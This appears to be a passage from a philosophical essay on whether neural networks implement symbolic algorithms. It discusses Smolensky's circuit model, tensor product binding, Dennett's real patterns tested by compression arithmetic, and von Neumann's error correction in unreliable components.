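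Carol Cleland argued that even if concepts are nothing more than patterns of activity, the right explanation may still be at the higher level. In an example she borrowed from Hilary Putnam, a cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across, because the peg and board are rigid and the peg is too big for the round hole. Calculating the forces between particles would add nothing to this explanation. This is a good defense of symbolic explanations where they succeed, but a weaker one where they fail. The geometry predicts what the peg will do, whereas the circuit's rule predicts the wrong answer for (1000, 0, 1, 0), and only the weights explain the answer the network gives.

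### Consciously following a rule

Smolensky made an exception for people who deliberately follow instructions, as a schoolchild does when first learning column addition. He thought a symbolic program describes such thinking closely, and he sketched how a network might do it. A network that can process language stores a verbal rule as a pattern of activity. When the situation matches the "if" part of the rule, that part of the pattern reactivates the rest, and the network carries out the action described. The memory retrieves one rule at a time, so the steps occur in sequence.

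With practice, the ordinary learning procedure builds connections that lead straight from the problem to the answer. Eventually these connections produce the answer before the first rule is retrieved, and the person no longer consciously follows rules. On this account, a beginner and an expert may give the same answers, although a symbolic program closely describes only how the beginner reaches them.

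Even a beginner's rule-following only approximates a symbolic program. The memory retrieves whichever rule fits the situation best, even if none fits well, while a symbolic program applies a rule only if its condition holds. Smolensky regarded this flexibility as an advantage but admitted that nobody could yet build such a system.

John McCarthy thought this was a serious gap. His *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) discusses NETtalk, a network with about 20,000 weights that had learned to read English text aloud. A person who is told that Q stands for a "ch" sound in Chinese names, and X for "sh", can use this at once when reading an English newspaper, clearly without readjusting thousands of connections. McCarthy asked how a network could do the same. Smolensky's stored rules suggest an answer, since he held that people can memorize a verbal rule quickly, without the long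 experience that direct connections need. But the rule has to work together with fluent reading, which is intuitive, and in 1988 the proposal had no working example.

### The circuit model

Smolensky's main example was a network that he and Mary Riley had built in 1984. It answers questions about an electrical circuit, which Smolensky's 1986 account describes as a battery and two resistors in series. A typical question is what happens to the current and the voltages if the second resistance rises while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same. For each quantity, the network can answer only "rises", "falls" or "stays the same".

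The feature units represent whether each quantity in the circuit rises, falls or stays the same. The question fixes some of these units, and the network fills in the others. The remaining units, called knowledge atoms, each stand for one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so one atom stands for "the current falls, the resistance stays the same, the voltage falls". If the current falls and the resistance rises, the voltage may rise, fall or stay the same, which takes three more atoms. The law allows 13 of the 27 possible combinations for the three quantities, so it is spread across 13 atoms, and no single unit or connection represents it.

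The connections run in both directions. Features that fit an atom's combination tend to switch the atom on, and an active atom pushes the features toward its combination. The harmony function measures how well everything fits together. In its 1986 form, each feature is +1 or −1, and every active atom contributes

strength × [(matching features − mismatching features) ÷ (features in the atom's combination) − κ]

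where κ is a threshold. To see what this does, suppose that each quantity takes two features, so that an atom for three quantities has six, and let κ be 0.8 and every strength 1. An atom that matches perfectly contributes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With one feature wrong, it contributes 4/6 − 0.8, or about −0.13, so the network does better with that atom off. The highest harmony available to any set of answers is then 0.2 for each law that they obey. This circuit has five: Ohm's law for each resistor and for the whole circuit, plus the rules that the two resistances add up to the total and the two voltages add up to the battery's.

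| Question | Total resistance | Current | First voltage | Second voltage | Laws obeyed | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second resistance rises: correct answer | rises | falls | falls | rises | 5 | 1.0 |
| Same question: a wrong answer | rises | falls | same | same | 4 | 0.8 |
| Contradictory question: one of the best answers | same | rises (given) | rises | rises | 3 | 0.6 |

The network searches for a state of high harmony by updating its units' values hundreds of times. Each update, which Smolensky called a microdecision, is partly random but more likely to choose the value with more harmony. A quantity called the temperature controls the randomness and drops to zero as the network settles. Along the way, groups of units settle on parts of the answer, and Smolensky called each of these events a macrodecision. A symbolic program that reasons step by step would conclude that the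 total resistance rises, so the current falls, so the first voltage falls, so the second voltage rises. The network's macrodecisions come in essentially the same order, although no unit contains instructions for these steps.

If the question has exactly one right answer and the network has unlimited time, the network provably finds that answer and never violates Ohm's law.

With too little time, the network can settle on a wrong answer. The one in the table breaks Ohm's law for the first resistor, where the current falls and the resistance is unchanged, so the voltage should fall. Changing that voltage to "falls" would repair Ohm's law, but the two voltages would no longer add up to the battery's. No change to a single quantity raises the harmony, so a short search can end at this answer. In the long run, the correct answer is e^(0.2/*T*) times as likely as this one at temperature *T*, which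 is about 7 times as likely at a temperature of 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.02. Ohm's law becomes strict only as the network cools, and a network that cools too fast may never reach these odds.

The network's answers also violate laws when the question contains a contradiction. For example, if both resistances and the battery's voltage stay the same but the current rises, no answer can obey all five laws. The best six answers obey three, and five of those six break Ohm's law somewhere in the circuit. The network settles on one of the answers that break the fewest laws, whereas a simple logic program may deduce anything from a contradiction.

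Smolensky concluded that the network never contained hard rules, although under ideal conditions it behaves as if it did. It runs the same updates whether or not its answer obeys Ohm's law. The law describes where the peaks of the harmony function lie, so the answer obeys the law if the question and the available time allow the network to reach one of those peaks. In Smolensky's terms, hard rules describe the circuit network's competence (what it can do in principle), while a different sort of process produces its performance (what it does in practice). In his working notes, McCarthy doubted that this was the distinction linguists draw. It seemed to him to be two ways of describing performance.

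The conclusion goes further than the model supports. Riley and Smolensky put the knowledge atoms in by hand, one for each combination that the laws permit. One could reasonably say that the network contains Ohm's law as a table, and that only its enforcement is soft. The philosopher Dan Lloyd pointed out in his commentary that individual units in this model stand for features of the task. The model is therefore a poor example of a system whose units lie below the level of concepts. The description "break as few laws as possible" is also short, uses ordinary concepts and correctly predicts the best answers even when the question is contradictory.

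### A logic for soft constraints

The linguist Reinhard Blutner made that last description mathematically precise for a related class of networks, Hopfield networks, in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (2004). In a Hopfield network, every connection has the same weight in both directions, and the units settle into a state of low energy, which amounts to high harmony. Nonmonotonic inference is reasoning in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, we conclude that Tweety flies when we hear that it is a bird, and withdraw that conclusion when we hear that it is a penguin.

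Blutner's translation treats each unit as a proposition that is true at +1 and false at −1. A positive connection between two units becomes the default rule "*p* if and only if *q*", and a negative one becomes "*p* if and only if not *q*". Each rule's weight is the strength of its connection. A connection of strength 2 adds 2 to the harmony when its rule holds and subtracts 2 when it fails, so the state with the most harmony is the one that breaks the smallest total weight of rules. Blutner showed that the inferences a network supports in its highest-harmony states correspond strictly to those of a weighted default logic.

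This is an exact symbolic description of a network that satisfies soft constraints, and it holds even when the constraints conflict. So soft constraints do not in themselves rule out an exact symbolic description. Robert Lindsay made a similar point in 1988, noting that symbolic programs can treat rules as preferences instead of strict conditions.

Smolensky thought that exact symbolic rules about concepts were generally unavailable, and Blutner's logic doesn't quite supply them. Its propositions belong to single units, so it is about concepts only if each unit stands for a concept, which Smolensky denied. If concepts are patterns over many units, the logic restates the weights in another notation, with one rule for each connection. It is then exact in the same way as an algorithm with so many patches that it is as long as the list of weights. The logic also describes where the network settles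 in the best case, not the steps it takes to get there. A network that stops early or gets stuck can give answers that don't follow from the logic.

Blutner identified a case in which only the ranking of the rules matters, not their exact weights. This happens when each rule outweighs all the weaker ones combined, as with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The result resembles optimality theory, an account of grammar that Smolensky had developed with the linguist Alan Prince in the early 1990s. In optimality theory, a language ranks its constraints, and the grammatical form is the one that does best on the highest-ranked constraint where the candidate forms differ.

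### Is approximation a way out of the dilemma?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, that a network either merely implements a symbolic system or fails to account for thought, depends on the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity. The classical explanation is that both thoughts have the same parts and that the mind's processes operate on those parts. A network, however, could be wired to have the first thought without being able to have the second. If it can have both because its states have parts and its processing operates on them, then according to Fodor and Pylyshyn it implements a classical system.

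Smolensky replied that distributed patterns do have parts, but only roughly. Pylyshyn had once suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined doing this and noted that the remaining pattern includes features such as brown liquid, a burnt smell and liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, leaves a different pattern. These patterns are similar but not identical, and he thought that their overlap plays much the same role as the identical symbol "coffee" does in a symbolic system.

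Louise Antony and Joseph Levine asked what it could mean to call a symbolic theory approximately true on this view. The theory explains behavior by structured representations and the operations performed on them. If a network contains neither, the theory gets the inputs and outputs roughly right, but its explanations are "fantasy". If the weights make the network's processing depend on the parts of such representations, the network implements the theory after all. This version of the dilemma is about what causes the behavior, so a closer numerical fit would not settle it.

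David Touretzky, a computer scientist who had built networks that process symbols, argued in *Issues in Symbol Processing* (1987) that comparing neural networks to a computer's circuitry is misleading. Engineers design the circuits to carry out a set of instructions, so a description in terms of those instructions loses nothing about what the machine computes. A learning procedure only reduces a network's errors, so there is no particular reason to expect the resulting network to have a symbolic description.

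But Touretzky did not accept the conclusion. Most of the learned networks of the time classified patterns or turned one pattern into another, and such tasks may not need symbols. A thermostat doesn't need them either, since a straight line on a graph of actual against desired temperature separates the cases where the furnace should be on from those where it should be off. He expected that any network able to do a sufficiently rich task, such as understanding language, would have to have something like a symbolic level. Later evidence partly supports him. The network that learned the two-pair task contained something close to the circuit's structure, although its training rewarded only correct answers.

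A third option is that a network has parts that affect its behavior but does not implement a symbolic theory exactly. Replacing the "John" part of a pattern with the "Mary" part could have the effect that the theory predicts in most contexts and a different effect in others. This answers the charge that the parts are a fantasy, and it is a coherent description of some networks. But it is an incomplete answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why thought is systematic at all, because saying that the parts are approximately there leaves unexplained why they are there. The circuit model has this structure because its builders put it in, but a trained network still requires an explanation of why training produces it.

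### How much became exact

A thought experiment in McCarthy's *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) shows that one step in the 1988 argument is weaker than it looked. It involves a computer that runs the programming language Lisp and is ordinary except for its holographic memory, which spreads every item over the whole device but returns it correctly on request. No particular place in the memory corresponds to any instruction, yet the program runs just as before. A network also spreads each concept over many units, but this is no reason to expect its rules to be approximate. McCarthy also wondered whether even the level of units would have a complete theory, but for artificial networks the weights and the arithmetic supply one.

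Smolensky's own later work supports McCarthy's point. *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990) gives a method for storing structures in distributed patterns from which the parts can be recovered without error. The method represents each item, called a filler, and each role it can play as a list of numbers. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and it stores several bindings at once by adding the results.

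Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the roles be (2, 1) for the one who loves and (1, 1) for the one who is loved. Binding John to the first role gives 2, 1, 4, 2, and binding Mary to the second gives 3, 3, 1, 1. The sum, 5, 4, 5, 3, represents "John loves Mary". Every unit now mixes the two bindings, but both fillers can be recovered exactly. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives 2, so the lover is (1, 2), which is John. A similar calculation recovers Mary as the one he loves. The method works for any fillers as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. With two units per filler number, at most two roles can meet this condition. If a third is added, the bindings interfere and the recovery becomes approximate.

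Here the same list represents John in every sentence, and the context enters only through the role, whereas in the coffee example the context altered the part itself. The representation of structure was approximate in 1988 but had since become exact under stated conditions.

The process did not become symbolic, though. A symbolic program would turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" by taking out both names, swapping them and putting them back. A single layer of weights can do it in one step, without extracting either name. It replaces the first number with three times the second minus the first, replaces the third with three times the fourth minus the third, and leaves the others unchanged. This turns 5, 4, 5, 3, the pattern for "John loves Mary", into 7, 4, 4, 3, the pattern for "Mary loves John". The same weights give the exact result for every pair of names.

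Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Smolensky's tensor-product method does not explain systematicity. When a classical system represents "John loves Mary", it also contains the symbol "John", which can have effects of its own. They argued that the parts of a representation in Smolensky's networks can't cause anything because they are only recoverable, never actually present. But if we change the stored pattern by the difference between Ann and John in the lover's role, the output of the swapping layer becomes exactly the pattern for "Mary loves Ann", which suggests that the parts do have effects. Their other objection, that the method permits systematicity without guaranteeing it, is harder to answer, because a network can use tensor products and still have weights that treat "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" quite differently.

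In *The Harmonic Mind* (2006), Smolensky and the linguist Géraldine Legendre stated explicitly that symbolic theory describes the structures in the mind and the functions it computes on them, while an account of units and activations explains how the mind computes those functions step by step. On this view, a network can compute exactly the same function as a symbolic algorithm without implementing that algorithm.

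A later version allowed some imprecision again. *Optimization and Quantization in Gradient Symbol Systems* (2014), by Smolensky, Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis, describes networks under two pressures. One favors states that satisfy the grammar, and the other pushes every position in a structure toward containing a single whole symbol. Before the second pressure dominates, a position can hold a blend, such as a strongly active "g" with a weaker "k". The paper applies this to speech production, where sounds produced by mistake often keep measurable traces of the intended sound. As with the laws in the circuit model, the symbols are exact only at the end points of the process.

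*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* (McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky, 2019) tried to reproduce the internal states of trained recurrent networks with tensor products of fillers and roles. The fit was very close for networks that had learned to store and repeat sequences of digits. For four networks trained on ordinary sentences, a representation of the words without their order fit almost as well as any richer structure. Training can therefore produce nearly exact symbolic structure that nobody built in, but whether it does seems to depend on the task.

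The most recent step is *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Roland Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), which starts from language models' ability to pick up an abstract pattern from an example in the prompt and apply it to new material. It introduces a language for writing production systems, which are programs made of "if this condition holds, do that" rules, and compilers that turn such programs into transformer weights. The compiled network follows the rules exactly, and the language is general enough to express any computation.

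The macrodecisions in the 1988 circuit model only resembled production rules, whereas these transformers implement production rules exactly. The process is therefore exact, as well as the structures and the function. This is consistent with Smolensky's original position, which was about human intuition and allowed that someone could translate a symbolic program into a network. However, the exactness comes from the compiler, and the existence of such weights doesn't show that a language model trained on text has learned anything like them.

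## The view that an inexact pattern can be real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that people who explain behavior by beliefs have found a pattern in it, and that a pattern can be real despite exceptions. Philosophers often framed the debate about beliefs as a choice between two outcomes, in which neuroscientists would either find beliefs in the brain or show that they are a fiction, and Dennett looked for a position in between. Antony and Levine framed the question about networks in the same way when they spoke of fantasy, since they assumed that a network either contains the structures a symbolic theory describes or doesn't. Dennett's test for real patterns applies to any data, including a record of a network's answers.

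### Bars in the noise

Dennett's first example is a set of six small pictures, or frames, printed by a single computer program. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black squares, and then adds random noise. One frame is almost perfect. Two others contain 25% noise and the squares are still easy to see, but nobody can see them in the noisiest frame.

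Dennett settles which frames contain the bars by asking how many bits it takes to transmit each one. Listing every dot takes 900 bits for any frame. The sender can instead give the rule "ten black, ten white" and list the dots that break it. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

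If nine of the 900 dots are the wrong color, it takes about 80 bits to report the number and positions of the exceptions. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 735 bits, which still leaves room for a short rule. If half are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 905 bits, so the rule saves nothing and the frame contains no bars, even though the program that made it started from bars.

This view answers the objection that any tolerance for error is arbitrary. A rule may have exceptions as long as describing them takes fewer bits than the rule saves, and that limit can be calculated.

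A pattern can be real even if no one notices it. Dennett points out that if we split one of the noisy frames into groups of four bits and write each group as a single character, the result looks random to a human reader, although it contains the same information.

### Gliders

Dennett's second example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on. If three are on, the cell will be on. If two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. This law has no exceptions, and anyone patient enough can use it to predict the whole grid.

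Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one step along the diagonal after four ticks. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. We can predict the grid much faster by thinking about gliders and eaters, but these predictions hold only if nothing interferes, since stray cells can break a glider.

The grid can hold a universal Turing machine, with streams of gliders for its tape, and that machine could play chess. An observer who knew it was playing chess could predict what the grid will do by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could still fail, because the program might play badly or debris might break the machine mid-game.

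Smolensky had described networks in much the same way, with exact laws for the units and approximate laws for anything larger. Dennett adds a reason to think that the approximate laws describe something real.

### Ten thousand answers

We can put the test network through the same procedure. Take 10,000 trials on the earlier mixture of equal pairs and random ones. The sender and the receiver both know the inputs, and the sender has to transmit the network's answers. "Same" and "different" are about equally common, so a plain list takes about 10,000 bits. The alternative has two parts:

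total length = bits for the rule + bits for its exceptions

The circuit's rule gives the network's answer on all but about 17 trials. There are about 2¹⁷⁸ ways to choose 17 trials out of 10,000, so locating the exceptions takes about 178 bits. Recording how many there are takes another 13. If the rule itself takes 50 bits, the total is 241 bits, or about 2% of the length of the plain list.

Suppose we add a 60-bit clause that predicts the errors: if both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other, answer "different". The sender then has no exceptions to locate, but still has to report that there are zero. Without the clause, encoding the exceptions takes about 0.018 bits per trial, so adding it shortens the total message after roughly 3,400 trials, when the network has made about six errors.

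| Trials | Plain list | Circuit and its exceptions | Patched algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 57 bits | 117 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 79 bits | 120 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 241 bits | 123 bits |
| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | about 1,840 bits | 127 bits |

These totals assume a typical number of errors, none in 100 trials and two in 1,000. The simple algorithm compresses small samples better and the patched one compresses large samples better, although the network is the same. On 100 trials, the patched algorithm is longer than even the plain list.

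The crossover point depends on the language of the description. The figures of 50 and 60 bits suit a language in which an equality test takes few bits to write and arithmetic takes many. In a language built around arithmetic, the one-line ratio rule from the discussion of exactness might be no longer than the circuit, in which case it would be the better description however short the record. A program that translates one language into the other has a fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as the record grows, but with a few thousand trials it can still determine which description is better.

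### Jones and Brown

Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones relies on the plain bars and accepts frequent losses. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated rule loses only 5% of the time. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his simple rule lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and the choice between them is practical, depending on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can spare.

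He can say the same about the test network. Jones would bet using the circuit and lose about once in 600 trials, while Brown would use the patched algorithm and never lose. However long the record grows, the circuit and its exceptions take up less than 2% of the space of a plain list, so the circuit is still a real pattern even if someone finds a better one.

Dennett also makes the stronger claim that two interpretations can conflict without any deeper fact making one of them right. In his example, Jones and Brown attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Their predictions usually agree, but they can differ even about whether she will kill herself. Each man is right in some of the disagreements, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve his interpretation. The claim doesn't fit the test network, because Brown is right in every disagreement there and Jones could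 improve his rule by studying his errors.

But Jones and Brown could agree about every future answer and still disagree about whether the answer to (1000, 0, 1, 0) is a mistake. In a footnote, Dennett recalls two people who predict a machine's behavior identically but interpret it as different Turing machines, and so disagree about which outputs are errors. He says the question "Which Turing machine is it really?" has no answer. On the exact view, the question does have an answer, because the network implements the patched algorithm and so made no mistake. On Dennett's view, we can use the circuit to describe the network, but we are no more justified in calling the answer wrong than in calling it correct.

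This test for being real is also easy to pass. On 10,000 trials, the circuit would pass even if it gave the wrong answer 45% of the time, because a rule that does slightly better than a coin toss saves a few bits. Few people would say that the network implements the circuit in that case.

### Stricter tests

The philosopher John Haugeland accused Dennett of wavering between two definitions of a pattern, one that requires someone who can recognize it and one that doesn't depend on any observer. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that the mathematical definition of randomness unites the two. Any sequence that isn't random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognize, even if that observer had to be the whole universe. This definition makes patterns objective, but it also includes regularities in a network that no human could ever use. *Real Patterns* leaves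 the choice among patterns to the observer's interests, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* objects that Dennett returns to treating patterns as mere instruments. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that how well a program fits the data doesn't depend on the observer, but that the best trade-off between length, accuracy and effort depends on what the observer needs.

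James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a criterion without this dependence on interests. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases outside the original data. They also required it to be non-redundant, meaning roughly that it carries some information that nobody could predict from another real pattern that takes less computation to unfold.

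Projectibility counts against the circuit. On the shifted inputs described earlier, where about 22% of the network's answers are wrong, the circuit still shortens a record of 10,000 answers, but only to about 7,600 bits. A cruder rule, "answer 'same' only if both pairs are equal", shortens it to about 2,100 bits. This rule mispredicts about 3% of the answers on the shifted inputs, but would mispredict a quarter of the answers on the original inputs. The ratio rule predicts every answer on both sets of inputs.

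Whether the circuit is also redundant depends on how much computation each rule takes. The circuit makes three comparisons, while the ratio rule takes two subtractions, a multiplication and a comparison. If the ratio rule takes less computation on a given machine, it makes the circuit redundant, because it already predicts everything the circuit gets right. If the circuit takes less, neither seems redundant, since only the ratio rule predicts the errors. It would be odd if the circuit's reality depended on how much computation a multiplication takes.

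McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, rejects both compression and projectibility as tests of whether a pattern is real. Suppose that a cause leaves its pattern in a set of data, and that this pattern gives the shortest description of the data. By changing other, unrelated causes, an experimenter can make a bogus pattern give a shorter description. The shifted inputs are an example, since they made the cruder rule the better description without changing any weights. McAllister also objects to any conventional limit on noise, such as 10%. He points out that any data can be split into any pattern plus a remainder, and concludes that if one pattern in the data is real, all of them are.

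Applied to networks, that conclusion would mean that every network implements every algorithm, each with its own amount of noise, like the rock that implements everything. But McAllister is asking how we could learn what the world contains from data alone, so he rules out prior assumptions about causes. Someone studying a network doesn't need that restriction, because they can inspect the weights, which show that the network takes differences and compares their sizes.

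Gładziejewski connects Dennett's test to the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose the model whose rule and exceptions have the shortest total description. Several descriptions can pass Dennett's test, because each only has to be shorter than the full list, but the principle selects the shortest. Gładziejewski argues that brains do something similar. According to predictive coding theory, the brain predicts its sensory signals and processes only the errors, which under suitable assumptions amounts to finding the most probable explanation of the signals. In these terms, a 60-bit clause starts out about 10¹⁸ times less probable than its absence, and six errors by the test network are enough to overcome those odds.

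The principle can rank only the models that somebody proposes. Gładziejewski illustrates it with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each error to keep the sums simple. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string takes 16 bits, so the second model ranks first. But the candidates did not include writing 01101110 twice, which takes 8 bits and reproduces the string with no errors. No general method can compute the shortest description of arbitrary data, so a researcher who finds that the circuit has a lower total than the alternatives can't rule out a better description that nobody has tried.

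### A pattern in behavior or a procedure inside?

These calculations use only the network's answers, but an algorithm is a specific procedure for producing those answers. For example, compressing a record of sorted lists would favor the shortest sorting program, even if a different one produced the lists.

Dennett's test ignores the process behind a pattern, which he considered an advantage. Jerry Fodor thought that if talk of beliefs predicts behavior, there must be a hidden process in the brain where the pattern exists in pure form, before noise obscures it. The frames with the black squares fit Fodor's account. Dennett then made another set by a nearly opposite process. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced positions to form blurred bars, then repeatedly changed groups of three dots to the color of the majority in each group. This produced fairly sharp edges without any instruction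 to draw bars.

Someone who looks closely can tell the two sets apart, because the edges in the second set are often a dot or so out of place. Dennett accepted this, but thought it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bars, even with good evidence about which process was at work. That is sensible for someone who wants to predict the dots, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which program printed them. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, similarly objected that Dennett systematically avoids explaining how the level of beliefs relates to more physical levels.

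Dennett's writing on neural networks suggests that he would not have called them implementations of symbolic algorithms at all. *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989) repeats a passage from 1986 in which he held that the behavior of such a system, described in psychological terms, is not the computation of some high-level algorithm. He saw no "direct translation or implementation relation" between that description and the activity of the units. A system shaped by selection or learning can follow a good rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

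Dennett gave the example of a unit that could be taken for the network's symbol for "dog" because it is active whenever the subject is dogs, while other units seem to be noise. He said that if you disable the dog unit, the network goes on recognizing dogs almost as well as before, but if you disable the noisy units instead, it stops working. He cited no experiment for this, and he declined to take a firm stand on whether connectionism would succeed. Still, his position at the time was close to Smolensky's. A symbolic description can pick out a real pattern in what a network does without being a procedure that the network carries out.

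Someone who wants more from the idea of real patterns can apply it to the network's internal states as well as its answers. Suppose we run the test network on 10,000 inputs of zeros and ones and record three facts about each trial: whether the first pair's hidden units are both zero, whether the second pair's are, and what the network answers. Listing these facts takes 30,000 bits. The circuit reproduces all of them without exceptions. If we use the method that only checks whether the total is even, we still have to list at least 10,000 bits of internal states. The only way to avoid listing them is to add the comparisons within each pair, which amounts to adding the circuit's first two gates.

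Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, gives another reason to examine a network's internal states. He thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model for science because its gliders appear in only one kind of data, while scientists accept an object as real when different kinds of measurement reveal it. An algorithm comes closer to meeting that standard if it compresses the record of the network's internal states as well as the record of its answers, although both records come from the same network.

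However, the result depends on what we record. With fractional inputs, the hidden units contain the sizes of the differences, such as 0.8 and 0.003. The circuit distinguishes only equal from unequal, so if we record these sizes to three decimal places, we must still list roughly 100,000 bits over 10,000 trials. The short instruction "subtract one number from the other" gives all the sizes, so the arithmetic describes the full record more briefly than the circuit does after only a few trials. The circuit becomes competitive only if we decide that all that matters is whether a difference is zero, and that decision is part of the translation between network and algorithm.

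The philosopher Tyler Millhouse argued in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021) that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view of simple high-level models as compressed records of detailed behavior. In *Really Real Patterns*, he then proposed judging a pattern by the length of the shortest program that computes its interpretation, meaning the translation from the physical system to the pattern. This handles the rock well, because the rock's translation has to list which physical conditions count as "A" and which as "B", and the list grows with every minute of the run. The test network's translation, "both units zero means equal", is short and never grows. A rotation of coordinates, like the one researchers needed for the network that learned the two-pair task, takes many more bits to specify, but that number is also fixed, and using the pattern to compress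 a long enough record can save more bits than the rotation requires.

A short translation and an accurate record don't show that the internal states have any effect. For the circuit with an idle variable, a description that includes the first pair's comparison compresses the record of that variable perfectly. Dennett held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has also found a causal power. His example was a "Free Lunch" sign, whose meaning predicts the crowd it draws in New York or Tokyo better than its lettering does. But he added that such powers can be tested by changing one thing and observing what else changes, and the idle variable fails that test.

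## The view that the algorithm is an idealization and departures from it are errors

Dennett's test lets us describe the test network by the circuit, but it gives us no reason to call the network's answer to (1000, 0, 1, 0) wrong. With ordinary computers, people both describe the machine by an algorithm and call its departures from the algorithm errors. An eight-digit pocket calculator can't show the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. A program that stores whole numbers in eight bits gets 0 for 255 + 1, because the result needs a ninth bit. A stray particle that flips one bit of memory can turn a stored 5 (0101) into 13 (1101). We still say that these machines add. Addition is then an idealization, a description that we keep because it explains what the machines do, even though we know it is false in some respects. The departures from it are errors. The same could be true of a neural network, if something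 makes its departures errors too.

### Reliable answers from unreliable parts

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied networks of simple switching parts, or "organs", that each give the wrong output with probability ε. He regarded error as an essential part of the process, not an accident.

Without correction, errors accumulate. One of his examples is an organ that stores a bit by feeding its output back into itself, with a chance ε of flipping the bit on each cycle. After *s* cycles, the bit is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*. If ε is 0.001, this falls to about 57% after 1,000 cycles, and in the long run the bit carries no information about its original value.

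His first remedy was to run three copies of a network on the same input and send their outputs to an organ that takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When ε is 0.1% and each copy is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.8% of the time, and a second round of voting reduces this to 0.12%. More rounds can't bring it below about 0.1%, because the last organ is itself unreliable. If ε is one sixth or more, each round of voting brings the output closer to a coin toss. Von Neumann's construction for an arbitrary network requires ε to be below 0.73%, and the number of organs roughly triples with each step in the longest chain. A chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion organs, and he called the procedure impractical.

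His second remedy, multiplexing, removes the limit that the last organ sets. Each signal travels on a bundle of many lines. For example, the bundle might count as 1 if at least 90% of its lines are active and as 0 if at most 10% are, with anything in between counting as a malfunction. Each logical step can degrade a bundle, so a restoring organ then shuffles the lines and takes majority votes among groups of three. If the restoring organ made no errors of its own, a bundle with 10% of its lines wrong would have 2.8% wrong after one restoration and 0.2% after two. If ε is small enough, a designer can make a malfunction as unlikely as desired by using enough lines.

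It seems right to say that an adder built this way adds, although any of its answers could be wrong. But the restoring organ moves a bundle toward whichever state most of its lines are in, so if 60% of the lines are wrong, repeated restoration makes nearly all of them wrong. We know this is a failure only because we know which circuit the designer meant to protect.

Voting also depends on errors being independent. Three copies of the test network all output 8.01 on (1000, 0, 1, 0), so a majority vote returns the wrong answer. Hardware can have the same problem. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions because a table built into the chip lacked some entries. Every chip of that design made the same mistakes, so a vote among them would not have caught the errors.

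### What makes an output a miscomputation

Alan Turing distinguished physical faults in a machine, which he called errors of functioning, from errors of conclusion. In 2013, Fresco and Primiero drew a related distinction between errors of functioning and errors of design, which *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) builds on. The specification and the design set the standard for correct behavior. To compute factorials with a program, someone specifies the task, defines a function on whole numbers, designs an algorithm, writes the code and finds a machine with enough memory. Something can go wrong at each stage. For instance, the algorithm might add where it should multiply, and the code would then correctly implement a bad algorithm. Floridi and colleagues conclude that an individual copy of a program can't fail to do what it is supposed to do, because the fault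 always lies in the design or the hardware.

On this account, the test network's answer to (1000, 0, 1, 0) would be a design error if the specification covers all numbers. The circuit is a suitable algorithm for the task, but the weights are a bad translation of it, and every copy of the network has the same problem. If the specification covers only zeros and ones, there is no error.

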